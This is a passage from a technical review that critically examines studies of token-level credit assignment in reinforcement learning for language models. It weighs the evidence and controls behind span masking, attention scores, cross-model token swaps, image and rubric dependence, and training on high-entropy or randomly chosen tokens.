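The base rate also matters for the 481 spans whose masking made the answer more likely, which the paper calls distractors. They make up 3.2% of the spans in incorrect responses and 4.9% in correct ones. Khandoga and colleagues note that 76.1% of distractors come from incorrect responses and suggest that verbose reasoning goes with failure, but most spans of any kind come from incorrect responses. *Learning to Focus*, a paper on training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, has more direct evidence that text can distract a model.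 It reports that removing distracting patterns from the context improved accuracy, which is a better outcome measure than the probability of an answer that may be wrong.

### Forcing a different token

Li, Dong and colleagues tested their attention score, FAI, by changing single tokens. They forced the model to write each of its few most probable tokens at positions with high or low FAI, then had it continue with the most probable token at every step. They compared the content words in the new and original continuations using the Jaccard overlap, the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

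On 70 school-level maths problems, the overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. The overlap was lower at the high-FAI positions in 87.14% of trials. If each continuation has 50 distinct content words, these averages correspond to about 35 and 39 shared words. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the average difference is about four words in 50.

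The forced token may not account for all of the missing overlap. The original responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sometimes picks less probable tokens, while the new continuations always use the most probable one. The continuation could therefore differ from the original even if the model were forced to write the original token. Measuring the overlap in that case would give a baseline, much as a replica floor does for resampling.

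The larger problem is that the test measures changes in wording, not correctness. In the egg problem, replacing "So" with "First" could change most of the next sentence and leave the answer at 157. Replacing "180" with "170" makes the answer wrong but changes only a few numbers, so the overlap stays high and the test would rank "180" below "So".

Li, Dong and colleagues conclude that FAI reflects a capacity that "causally governs" how the model plans and executes its reasoning. They show examples in which a change at a high-FAI token altered the solution's method or even its correctness, but do not report how often either happened. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that attention locates influential positions without giving a complete causal account. The data support a version of this weaker claim, since changes at high-FAI tokens affect later wording somewhat more than changes at other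 tokens.

Researchers could test whether FAI identifies tokens that decide the answer by counting wrong answers instead of changed words, as Li, Kang and colleagues did when they replaced each token with the model's second choice. They should also compare tokens at matching positions. High-FAI tokens become more common towards the end of a response, where less text remains to be changed, and a few words can greatly change the overlap between two short continuations.

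### Swapping tokens between two models

*Sparse but Critical* measures correctness. Its experiments pair a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by RLVR. In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model picks each token where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token predictions exceeds a threshold. In reverse cross-sampling, the trained model writes and the base model picks the tokens at the divergent positions.

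The researchers also limited the number of handovers, after which the model that started the solution finished it alone. They sampled 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and found how many tokens they had to change to reach the other model's accuracy.

| Model that writes | Model that picks at divergent positions | Positions handed over | Tokens changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Trained with GRPO | 7.58% | 3.86% (38) | 8.23% → above 25% |
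| Trained with GRPO | Base | 8.3% | 5% (29) | 25.52% → below 8.3% |
| Base | Trained with DAPO | 11.9% | 7.8% (280) | 8.23% → above 44% |
| Trained with DAPO | Base | 14.9% | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

The 3.86% figure counts only tokens that changed. The trained model generated the token at nearly twice as many positions, but about half the time it picked the same token the base model would have.

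This is much stronger evidence than a change in wording. The base model reached the trained model's accuracy without the small shifts in probability that training produced, so training didn't improve these models through thousands of such shifts that mattered only in combination.

Part of the result follows from how the positions were chosen. If the threshold were zero, the trained model would take over wherever the two predictions differed at all, and the mixture would be identical to the trained model. The paper proves a more general version for a threshold ε on the KL divergence:

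```
KL(mixture ‖ trained model) ≤ ε × expected number of tokens the base model picks
```

A low enough threshold therefore guarantees that the mixture behaves like the trained model. The experiments use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the paper has a similar but more complicated result. In practice the guarantee is weak. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 tokens left to the base model, the bound is 27 nats, which would allow the mixture and the trained model to behave very differently. The researchers expect the typical divergence at those tokens to be far below the threshold. The experiment adds a measurement of how few tokens are enough, but that number depends on the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each configuration, from 0.002 to 0.1.

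The cross-sampling experiments intervene only at divergent positions, so they don't show what the same number of swaps would do elsewhere. Random positions would be too weak a control because the two models agree almost exactly at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under GRPO, so most of the swaps would change nothing. A better control would use the trained model's tokens at an equal number of positions where the base model is most uncertain. If accuracy rose nearly as much, divergence would have little advantage over predictive entropy, which can be computed before any training.

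The reverse experiment needs a control even more, because it is easier to break a solution than to repair one. The researchers observe that most of the base model's substitutes were plausible, and that even tokens a reader would consider interchangeable could change the course of the reasoning. The fall in accuracy might partly reflect how fragile long solutions are. A control could replace the same number of tokens with others that are as unlikely under the trained model as the base model's substitutes. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss of what the model learned in training would not explain the original drop.

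Limiting the number of handovers also confounds their number with their position. The first ten handovers are always at the ten earliest divergent positions, so the curve of accuracy against handovers can't show whether an early handover matters more than a late one. Accuracy rose gradually in the experiment, and the first few handovers already helped. Making ten handovers at randomly chosen divergent positions would separate the two effects.

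### Changing the image

Another kind of intervention keeps the response fixed and changes the model's input. Huang and colleagues black out random patches of the image and measure, at each token, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original image and with the altered one. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise instead. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) removes the whole image and argues that the KL divergence then isolates the causal effect of vision on each token.

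The score measures a causal effect, but only on the next token. Suppose a diagram labels an angle 37° and the response reads "The angle is 37°, so the other is 90° − 37° = 53°." If damaging the image cuts the probability of the first "37" from 0.95 to 0.02, the divergence there is about 3.5. The second "37" and the "53" score close to zero because the model can copy the former from the text and calculate the latter. All three numbers may be needed for the answer, but only the first requires looking at the image.

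A token's score also depends on which parts of the image are masked. If random patches cover half the image, a small label such as "37°" stays visible about half the time, and when it does, its token scores almost nothing. A method that draws the patches once per response would therefore give the same token a high score in some runs and a low score in others. Averaging over several draws would help, but each additional draw would require another pass.

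Both groups chose their measure of divergence largely by its results in training. Huang and colleagues preferred the KL divergence because it outperformed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while Jin and colleagues found the reverse. They also preferred noise to a masked image because its average accuracy was 0.28 percentage points higher, and suggest that noise is more informative because it preserves the image's overall structure. None of these comparisons tests which version better identifies tokens that depend on the image.

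Jin and colleagues' final score contains a further choice that works against its purpose. It combines the divergence j with the change in entropy d, and then multiplies by the entropy h, with each quantity rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the response:

```
score = [1 − (1 − j)^0.7 · (1 − d)^0.3] · h
```

They developed the score because entropy misses tokens that the model reads confidently from the image. For such a token, with j = 0.9, d = 0.8 and h = 0.02, the bracket is 0.88 but the score is only 0.018. A token that barely depends on the image, with j = d = 0.2 and h = 0.8, scores 0.16, nine times as much. The combined score still misses fewer of the most image-dependent tokens than entropy alone, about 20% compared with 41%. It selects tokens that are both uncertain and dependent on the image, which may be a sensible target for training, but a low score doesn't mean that the model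 ignored the image.

### Checking the tokens with a second change

*Not All Tokens See Equally* supports its score by showing that high values correlate with visual content words and factual accuracy. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* offers a more useful check than correlation. It removed the image for responses to geometry problems and ranked 1,050,423 reasoning tokens by how much the predictions changed. The top 3.2% accounted for 74.1% of the total change, so their predictions changed about 88 times as much on average as those for the rest.

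The researchers then kept the same two groups of tokens, left the image out, and compared the model's predictions given a checklist's original answers with its predictions given flipped ones. Predictions for the selected tokens again changed more than those for the others. Because this test didn't use the image, the selection can't merely reflect a reaction to the image's absence.

Some tokens might still respond to any change in the context because the model is unsure what to write. Flipping a fact irrelevant to the problem would test for this. If the selected tokens responded as much as before, they would be sensitive to context changes in general and not tied to visual information.

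### Changing the prompt

*CoRT* applies the same idea to written instructions, in training where a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) determines the reward. It takes a finished response and computes each token's log-probability twice, once with the criteria in the prompt and once with a matched prompt that omits them. It then converts the differences into bounded weights. The paper calls the difference a proxy for dependence on the rubric, which is an appropriately limited claim.

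*Using Experience Twice* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that act over several turns. Both replays keep the same response tokens, earlier context and temperature settings, so only the inserted rubric differs. The importance-sampling ratio still uses the original context, so the rubric affects how much credit a token gets while the policy still learns to respond without it.

Like an image score, a rubric score tends to give more weight to the point where information first enters the text. Suppose a criterion requires a drug's side effects. Adding the criterion might raise the probability of starting a sentence with "Side" from 0.2 to 0.6, a difference of 1.1 in log-probability. Once the response contains "Side effects include", the probability of "nausea" might be 0.50 with the criterion and 0.48 without it, a log-probability difference of only 0.04, so the word that satisfies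 the criterion would get almost no extra credit.

An unrelated rubric of the same length would make a good control, because any extra text may shift the predictions a little, and tokens that react equally to both rubrics aren't responding to the criteria. *CriPO* (2026) instead examines what kinds of token its rubric-based comparison selects in answers to medical questions. It argues that correcting most kinds could help, because formatting preserves the organisation, connectives preserve the reasoning, and facts and numbers preserve the content. It expresses doubt only about grammatical function words. Since nearly any selection could be justified this way, the kinds of token selected are little evidence for the score.

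### Weighting regions of an image

The image scores so far pick out words in a response, but random patches or noise over the whole picture can't show which region those words depended on. Finding that region requires damaging one area at a time, which takes 16 extra passes per response for a 4 × 4 grid and 256 for a 16 × 16 grid.

The method of Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues weights regions when it trains image generators, whose tokens are patches of the picture. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue table, high weights on the cube would show only that the prediction there depends on the prompt, however convincing they looked. A direct test would regenerate the highly weighted patches and, separately, an equally large area elsewhere, then compare how much the reward changes in each case.

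Agreement with regions that people marked would be weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that attention in a model's deeper layers often falls on the correct part of an image even when the answer is wrong. A method could therefore match the human annotations closely and still give weight to evidence that the model attended to but didn't use. They also describe PEPO, which weights text tokens by visual similarity, and criticise similarity as an indirect proxy. Separately covering the marked region and a control region of the same size, then comparing how many answers change, would test whether the answers depend on the marked region.

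### From influence to training

Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't determine where an update does the most good. In the buffet problem, suppose the policy writes the 6 in "1/6 × 36 = 6" with probability 0.999 and starts its solution with "Break" half the time. An update changes a token's raw score in proportion to the token's weight times one minus its probability. In a correct rollout where the 6 has weight 4 and "Break" has weight 1.92, the changes are proportional to 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 for the 6 and 1.92 × 0.5 = 0.96 for "Break". The score of "Break", a filler word, therefore rises 240 times as much as the score of the calculated 6, despite having less than half the weight.

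A weight of 4 would have a larger effect on a rare mistake, such as writing 5 instead of 6, because the update against an improbable token is already large. But masking cannot distinguish the mistake from the correct steps around it.

Dependence on an image has the same limitation, since a label that the policy always reads correctly can score as high as one it often misreads. Divergence between a base model and a trained one comes closer to showing where there was room to learn, but it can be measured only after training. It also records where one run changed the policy, and further updates may not help in the same places. *Sparse but Critical* weighted tokens by how far the policy had just moved, and accuracy rose whether the weights favoured the tokens with the most movement or the least.

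## Training on only the highest-scoring tokens

A selection experiment tests which tokens a model can still learn from. The policy generates complete rollouts and receives its reward as usual, but the training step keeps only the updates from a chosen fraction of the tokens. If the model learns as much as it does from all the tokens, it didn't need the discarded updates. A different subset of the same size might have worked just as well, though, so the kept tokens may not matter more than the others.

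### The 80/20 experiment

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO on about 17,000 maths problems. In each batch they kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest predictive entropy. They compared this with ordinary training on all tokens by sampling 16 answers to each question in six maths benchmarks. In the table, each cell gives the result for all tokens and then for the top 20%.

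| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.33 → 34.58 | 25.42 → 26.25 | 53.71 → 54.23 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 45.21 → 50.42 | 38.13 → 42.92 | 61.40 → 64.39 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 55.83 → 63.54 | 45.63 → 56.67 | 66.59 → 70.69 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Keeping 10% of the tokens instead of 20% slightly lowered the performance of the two larger models and made little difference to the smallest. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, which were not part of its training. When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its accuracy fell substantially. They conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all the gains from RLVR, and that the advantage of training on them alone grows with model size.

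The trend with model size is based on three pairs of runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and no run that trained on randomly chosen tokens. About three-quarters of the largest model's average gain comes from the two AIME exams, which have 30 problems each.

Selection also kept the policy's overall entropy higher and made its responses 24–61% longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that selection helps by preserving exploration. Longer responses alone can't explain the gains, because the smallest model improved by only half a point when its responses grew by 37%, while the largest model improved the most with the smallest relative increase in length.

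### Most of the update is already there

Training on the top 20% of tokens can match full training simply because those tokens account for most of the update. Suppose one token in five resembles "multiply" in the egg problem (probability 0.60) and the other four resemble "180" (0.999). The push on a token shrinks as its probability nears 1, so, ignoring the advantage, the squared push averages 0.24 for tokens like "multiply" and 0.001 for tokens like "180". The top fifth by entropy then contributes 98% of the total squared push, and discarding the rest hardly changes the update.

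Real responses are less extreme. In a sample of a million tokens, Wang and colleagues found that about half had entropy below 0.01, but the cutoff for the top 20% was 0.672, so "Multiply", at 0.673, would only just qualify. The policy was therefore fairly uncertain at some of the discarded tokens. Even so, small updates could explain much of the poor result from training on the lowest 80%, whatever part those tokens play in the reasoning.

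The same problem affects a test in which Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours its most probable tokens. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt AIME accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. But halving the temperature moves a probability of 0.60 to 0.69 and leaves 0.999 almost unchanged, so lowering it at low-entropy positions could hardly have had an effect. Raising it at those positions could make the model write nonsense, so the tokens there clearly influence the answer, even if the policy has little left to learn about them.

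Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, suggest that gradient size explains the 80/20 result. They prove that as the sampled token's probability approaches 1, the ratio between the logarithm of entropy and the logarithm of the length of the gradient with respect to the raw scores also approaches 1. In Qwen2.5 models, entropy and gradient length rise together within a response, but this relationship does not hold between responses because the advantage also scales the update. Their method therefore ranks tokens by entropy multiplied by the size of the coefficient on the gradient, which is usually close to the advantage. They report that training on the top 20% of tokens by this ranking scores about one to three points higher on maths benchmarks than training on the top 20% by entropy.

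Multiplying entropy by the advantage also changes which rollouts the policy learns from. If two of eight rollouts are correct, their advantages are three times as large in magnitude as those of the wrong ones, so a token in a correct rollout ranks equally with a token in a wrong one that has three times its entropy. On an easy prompt, where only two rollouts fail, the method favours the failed rollouts instead. The improvement over ranking by entropy alone might come from this shift as much as from a better choice of positions.

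Selecting tokens by entropy alone may also shift the balance. He and colleagues found that the entropy distributions of tokens from successful and failed rollouts nearly coincide at low entropy, but that tokens from failed rollouts are denser in the high-entropy tail. Training on only that tail therefore devotes more of the update to lowering probabilities, which could help keep the policy exploring. Training on a random subset with the same proportion of tokens from failed rollouts would test this.

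### A random fifth of the tokens

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* includes a control that the original experiment lacked, training on a random 20% of tokens. In a small diagnostic set-up with Qwen3-8B-Base, this control reached 42.60% accuracy, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, the accuracies were 41.56% and 43.09%.

The paper describes the first result as recovering 97.8% of full-token performance, but this percentage includes the model's performance before training. If the base model had scored 33.55%, for example, full training would have added 10 points and training on the random subset 9.05, or about 90% of the gain. That would still be a lot for tokens chosen without any score, so matching full training with a fifth of the tokens, as Wang and colleagues did at 8 billion parameters, is little evidence that the highest-entropy tokens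 were the right ones to train on.

A second set-up used the full training data and compared several subsets of tokens. Anchors are the 20% of tokens in each response with the lowest attention entropy, and explorers are the 20% with the highest. The last column includes the standard deviation across runs.

| Tokens kept | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
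| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Highest predictive entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
| Anchors | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 ± 0.43 |
| Explorers, all eight runs | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 ± 10.64 |
| Explorers, three surviving runs | 12.31 | 37.18 | 22.73 | 70.98 | 35.80 ± 0.82 |

High-entropy tokens beat random ones by 0.65 points on average. With three runs of each, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.8, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage for high-entropy tokens. The average also combines better results on MATH and Minerva with much worse results on AIME, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues saw their largest gains.

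A selection experiment can show that a subset of tokens isn't enough to learn from. Training on only the first 20% of each response taught the model almost nothing. Training on the last 20% worked better, but much less well than training on all tokens. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest predictive entropy left accuracy near zero on most measures, and responses shrank to almost nothing.

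Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also succeeded with random tokens in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a random half of the tokens, using the Horvitz–Thompson correction to keep the average update unchanged, and matched the results of full GRPO over five runs. The correction makes a typical token gradient about 1.4 times as large when half the tokens are kept, and 2.2 times as large when a fifth are. Training software often shortens gradients above a set length, and Sang and colleagues found that training became unstable when this happened too often. A random subset can therefore do badly because its updates are noisy, even if it leaves out nothing the model needs.

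### Anchors, explorers and the surviving runs

Anchor-only training was stable but ended 2.7 points below full training and 2 points below training on random tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* describes the shortfall as clearest on AIME, but in the table, anchor-only training nearly matches full training on AIME and falls furthest behind on MATH.

Explorer-only training collapsed in five of eight runs. Some of these runs began producing very short responses, some had sudden jumps in response length, and others gradually lost accuracy. The overall averages imply that the collapsed runs scored about 13.9 on average and practically zero on AIME. The other three averaged 35.80, more than full training did.

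Quoting only those three compares the best outcomes of one method with all the outcomes of another. Someone who trains on explorers can't choose in advance whether a run will collapse, so the expected result is 22.10. The definition of collapse makes the bias worse because it includes runs whose validation accuracy rises and then declines. Runs are therefore excluded partly for scoring badly, which helps explain why the rest scored well.

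Selection among ordinary runs probably doesn't explain the whole AIME result. Picking the best three of eight runs raises their average by about 0.9 standard deviations. Given the spread of the full-token runs, that would lift the AIME score from 5.83 to about 6.6, not to 12.31. Explorers may therefore be useful for hard problems, as the paper suggests. But the 6.5-point lead is only about two problems on a 30-problem exam. On the other three benchmarks, the survivors averaged slightly less than full training (43.63 against 43.91). The paper's text gives the survivors 46.13 on those three benchmarks, which doesn't match its table.

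The collapses appeared early, at about step 22 on average, so one could stop a failing run there and start again. At the observed rate, this would take between two and three attempts per success. A fair comparison would give full training the same number of attempts and keep its best run too.

The paper calls the surviving runs a "conditional diagnostic", not a comparison of methods. But it also ranks random tokens between anchors and explorers, and in this table that order holds only if explorers are judged by their surviving runs. Over all eight runs, both subsets chosen by attention entropy did worse than random tokens.

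The size of the update doesn't fully explain the collapses. The main experiments average the loss over only the kept tokens, which gives each one five times the weight it would have in an average over the whole response. Explorer runs learned little with the smaller weight, and their responses often became very short, while with the larger weight their gradients and response lengths fluctuated wildly. Anchor runs were stable with either weight.

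### When entropy did beat random tokens

Jin and colleagues also compared training on high-entropy tokens with training on random ones, in text and with images, and ran each setting three times. In text, they found that high-entropy tokens worked much better.

| | *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | Jin and colleagues, text | Jin and colleagues, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct |
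| Training problems | DeepScaler and MATH | 54,400 maths problems | 2,100 visual problems |
| Longest response allowed | 8,192 tokens | 10,240 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Test | Four maths benchmarks | AIME 2024 | Five visual benchmarks |
| All tokens | 34.39 | 19.98 | 56.53 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 34.35 | 21.38 | 56.24 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 | 16.42 | 56.04 |

The worst of the three high-entropy runs (20.01) scored higher than the best of the three random ones (17.20), so the text result doesn't depend on a single seed. The advantage over full training is less certain because it averages 1.4 points and the two sets of runs overlap.

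The two studies disagree even more on AIME alone, so the choice of benchmark can't explain why they disagree about text. On AIME, training on high-entropy tokens scored five points higher than training on random ones in Jin and colleagues' runs, but six points lower in the other study.

The stage of training is a more plausible explanation. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* reports a score of 5.83 on AIME after full training from Qwen3-8B-Base, whereas Wang and colleagues reached 33.33 on the 2024 exam from the same base model with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The first study may have tested a policy that was still learning basic things, which almost any sample of tokens can teach. Its reward scheme supports this explanation. A missing answer box scored −2, a wrong boxed answer −1 and a correct one 1, so the policy was partly learning to put its answer in a box.

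Something also seems to have held back the random runs in Jin and colleagues' text experiment. Training on a random 80% of tokens scored 17.40, 2.6 points below training on all of them. Dropping one token in five should add only a sixteenth of the sampling variance that dropping four in five adds, yet going from a random 20% to a random 80% closed only about a quarter of the gap to full training. Sampling noise would not normally leave so large a gap. Until someone explains it, the five-point advantage at 20% may overstate what entropy contributes.

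A third comparison in text found little benefit from entropy selection, though it had no random control. Lv and colleagues, who proposed the Relative Surprisal Index, trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO and tested them on three years each of AIME and AMC, an easier competition. Models trained on the top 20% of tokens by entropy scored 11.64 at 1.5 billion parameters, 17.86 at 3 billion and 29.88 at 7 billion, compared with 12.15, 18.53 and 29.05 for models trained on all tokens. These results fit the idea that larger models benefit more, but each figure comes from one seed. Entropy selection lowered AIME scores at all three sizes, and the gain at 7 billion came entirely from AMC.

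All the random-token results above come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' large gains came from models with 14 and 32 billion, so a random control at those sizes would test their claim most directly.

### Entropy selection with images

With images, the choice of tokens made very little difference. Jin and colleagues' averages ranged only from 55.75 for a random 10% of tokens to 56.53 for all of them. The untrained model averages 52.18 on the same five benchmarks, so a random 20% kept about 89% of the gain from training and the top 20% by entropy kept 93%. (The ± figures printed beside these averages are variances, which makes the runs look more consistent than they were. The ±0.04 for the top 20% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2.)

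Jin and colleagues attribute the weak result to tokens that depend on the image but have low entropy. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the text runs also used DAPO, far more training problems, much longer responses and different tests. A model might easily learn a small set of short problems from any subset of tokens, with or without images. Training on short text problems with the same recipe as the visual runs would show whether the images matter.

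In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues trained on about 4,200 visual problems and tested on seven benchmarks. Training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy gave an average score of 56.54, and the top 40% gave 56.50, both slightly below the 57.11 from training on all tokens. The gap was larger for a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 48.18 and 48.60 against 50.02. The experiment had no control that trained on randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show whether a different fifth of the tokens would have done better.

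The paper's own method, VEPO, keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest combined score for image dependence and entropy. It averaged 58.82 with the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.7 points above full training. Leaving entropy out of the score still gave 57.89, so image dependence may account for much of the improvement. Training on only the 80% of tokens that VEPO discards raised the average from the untrained model's 50.07 to 53.60, about half the gain from full training, so the model can evidently learn a good deal from them.

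The 58.82 is also the highest score among 15 combinations of two settings, the balance between the visual signals and the fraction of tokens kept. Jin and colleagues report all 15 on the benchmarks they use for the main comparison. The average is 57.06, almost the same as full training, and seven combinations beat full training. On the smaller model, VEPO scored 51.33, 1.3 points above full training, which is a partial check if that model used the settings chosen for the larger one.

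Lv and colleagues chose a setting in a similar way, reporting whichever of three upper bounds worked best at each model size. With those bounds, their filter beat GRPO by 2.10, 3.30 and 2.19 points at the three sizes. All nine combinations of bound and size beat GRPO, which is encouraging, but the average gain across the nine was 1.26 points, half the average of the three highlighted gains.

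## Training with random, reversed and shuffled weights

Selecting tokens is the most extreme kind of weighting, because it gives every other token a weight of zero. Softer methods keep all the tokens and change how much each one counts, which also changes the size of the update and how unevenly it is spread across the response. Control runs keep some of these side effects but remove the link between the score and the tokens.

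### What each control rules out

Suppose a method assigns the weights in the first row of the table to four steps of a solution to the egg problem. The other rows show the weights that control runs might use instead, and what it would mean if training with those weights improved the model just as much.

| Run | "Let me think" | 12 × 15 = 180 | 180 − 23 = 157 | "157 are whole" | If it does equally well |
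|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under test | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Matched total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Larger updates are enough |
| Random | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | Any uneven weights are enough |
| Shuffled | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | This set of weights is enough, wherever they fall |
| Position-only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | A fixed schedule is enough |
| Reversed | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | The direction of the score doesn't matter |

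The matched-total run tests for a hidden change in step size. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant multiplier mostly cancels. A multiplier that changes during training or differs between responses does not cancel in the same way.

Random weights are an easy control to beat. If they don't depend on the text, they add only noise and leave the direction of the average update unchanged. Shuffled weights are a stricter control because they reuse the method's real weights, including the extremes, but assign them to the wrong steps. Position-only weights replace each score with the average score at that position across many responses, so they keep any tendency to favour the beginning, middle or end.

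Results from reversed weights are the hardest to interpret. In the table, the reversed weights average 2 instead of 1.5, so reversing them also changes the total weight. A reversed run that does worse than unweighted training shows that the reversed weights are harmful, but not that the original ones help. Reversing a score also reverses everything that correlates with it, so a score that merely favoured long steps could produce the same result.

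### Span masking

Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on school-level maths for 500 steps, with three seeds for each kind of weight. The table gives test accuracy with its standard deviation. The p-values compare masking weights with uniform ones.

| Model | Masking weights | Uniform | Random | Reversed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 81.9 ± 0.9 | 0.112 |
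| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.5 | 0.125 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points equal 10 to 14 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. With only three pairs of runs, the average gain must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three differences to reach p = 0.05. Only Qwen2.5-3B meets this threshold, and it would still be significant after correcting for testing three models. Since all three models improved, there is probably a small benefit.

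The evidence for faster learning is weaker. Khandoga and colleagues report that the weighted runs reached the unweighted runs' final accuracy by step 100, 125 or 225, depending on the model. But the unweighted runs may have reached it early too. For Qwen3-1.7B, their accuracy averaged 82.5 over training, only 0.9 below its final value, so they must have spent much of the run close to that value. A fair comparison would use the step at which the unweighted runs first reached their final accuracy. The weighted runs also took 32–74% longer for the same number of steps.

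The loss is divided by the number of tokens, not by the sum of the weights, so the weights change its total. Khandoga and colleagues report that the highest-scoring 26.3% of tokens receive 42.5% of the total weight. Most of those tokens have the maximum weight of 4, which implies an average weight of about 2.4 over all tokens. The random weights are uniform between 0.5 and 4, so they average 2.25. Because these averages are close, the random run is a reasonable control for total weight, though it was not designed as one. Its results suggest that larger updates don't explain the gains.

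The random run is a much poorer control for uneven weighting because it draws a new weight for each token, whereas masking gives every token in a span the same weight. Averaged over a span of 20 tokens, the random weights have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of only 0.23, so every span gets nearly the same emphasis. Under masking, one span can get eight times the weight of another. Shuffling the masking weights among the spans of a response would preserve both the equal weights within each span and the differences between spans.

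Random weights lowered accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B by 0.9 points, the same amount that masking raised it. There is little theoretical reason to expect a real effect from independent random weights this mild, because they add only about a twentieth of the sampling variance that training on a random 20% of tokens would. The drop is therefore probably noise, and noise of that size could also account for much of the gain from masking on the same model.

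The reversed runs did worse than uniform training on all three models, though by only 0.3 points on Qwen2.5-3B. Longer spans and spans in the middle third of a response tend to score higher, so reversed weights favour short spans, openings and endings. A run that weighted spans by length alone might produce the same ordering of results, so this ordering needn't mean that masking finds causal structure.

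On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the method had no consistent benefit. It was 1.1 points ahead of unweighted training at step 25, 2.9 behind at step 250 and 0.3 behind at step 300. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program works only if many parts are right, so no single span matters as much as a calculation does in maths. They also point out that their span detector doesn't look for loops or conditionals. The weights may have fallen on arbitrary pieces of code. Repeating the experiment with a detector built for code would show which explanation is right.

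### Credit for planning and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues use a simpler conversion. They multiply the advantage of a selected 40% of tokens by 1.5 and leave the rest unchanged, which gives an average weight of 1.2. One version selects tokens by FAI, the attention a token receives from later text. Another selects tokens where WAAD, a measure of how far back a token attends, changes sharply. The third version, coupled credit, starts from the FAI selection. If a selected token depends mostly on the words just before it, part of its bonus goes to the earlier token that introduced the phrase.

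The control, random credit, gives the bonus to randomly chosen tokens. Because the weights take only two values, this is the same as shuffling the weights if both runs select the same number of tokens. The researchers tested the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with interlocking clues.

| Credit | Countdown | ZebraLogic | Maths, Qwen3-8B-Base |
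|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 52.6 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 89.3 | 39.6 |
| High predictive entropy | 57.7 | 90.3 | 40.1 |
| WAAD | 59.9 | 91.4 | 41.3 |
| FAI | 60.4 | 93.2 | 42.1 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 93.5 | 43.2 |

On Countdown, random credit gains 2.4 points, compared with 10.5 for coupled credit. With 512 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points, so the random gain may be noise. On ZebraLogic, random credit gains 5.4 points, compared with 9.6 for coupled credit. The gain from random credit didn't come from attention, so only about 4 of the 9.6 points can be attributed to the attention scores.

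The maths results are more convincing. Across eight combinations of model and response length, the average score with random credit stayed within 0.3 points of GRPO. Coupled credit beat both in every combination, and its lead over GRPO was at least 0.9 points, reaching 5.8 on the smallest model. Another run gave the bonus to nearly all tokens, which roughly controls for total weight. It scored 39.8, so larger updates don't explain coupled credit's 43.2 either.

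But the gain depends heavily on the settings. With Qwen3-8B-Base, coupled credit scored 43.2 when it selected 40% of the tokens, but between 40.2 and 40.7 when it selected 20%, 60% or 80%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, where unweighted GRPO scored 37.1, attention from the middle third of the layers gave 39.2. The top third gave 36.4, the bottom third 36.6 and layers from the whole network 35.1. Averaging over all heads instead of the selected ones gave 36.5. Most of these variants were worse than no weighting, so the results support one particular version of the score rather than a general claim that attention marks the tokens to train on. The researchers also compared the versions on the same benchmarks they used for the main result.

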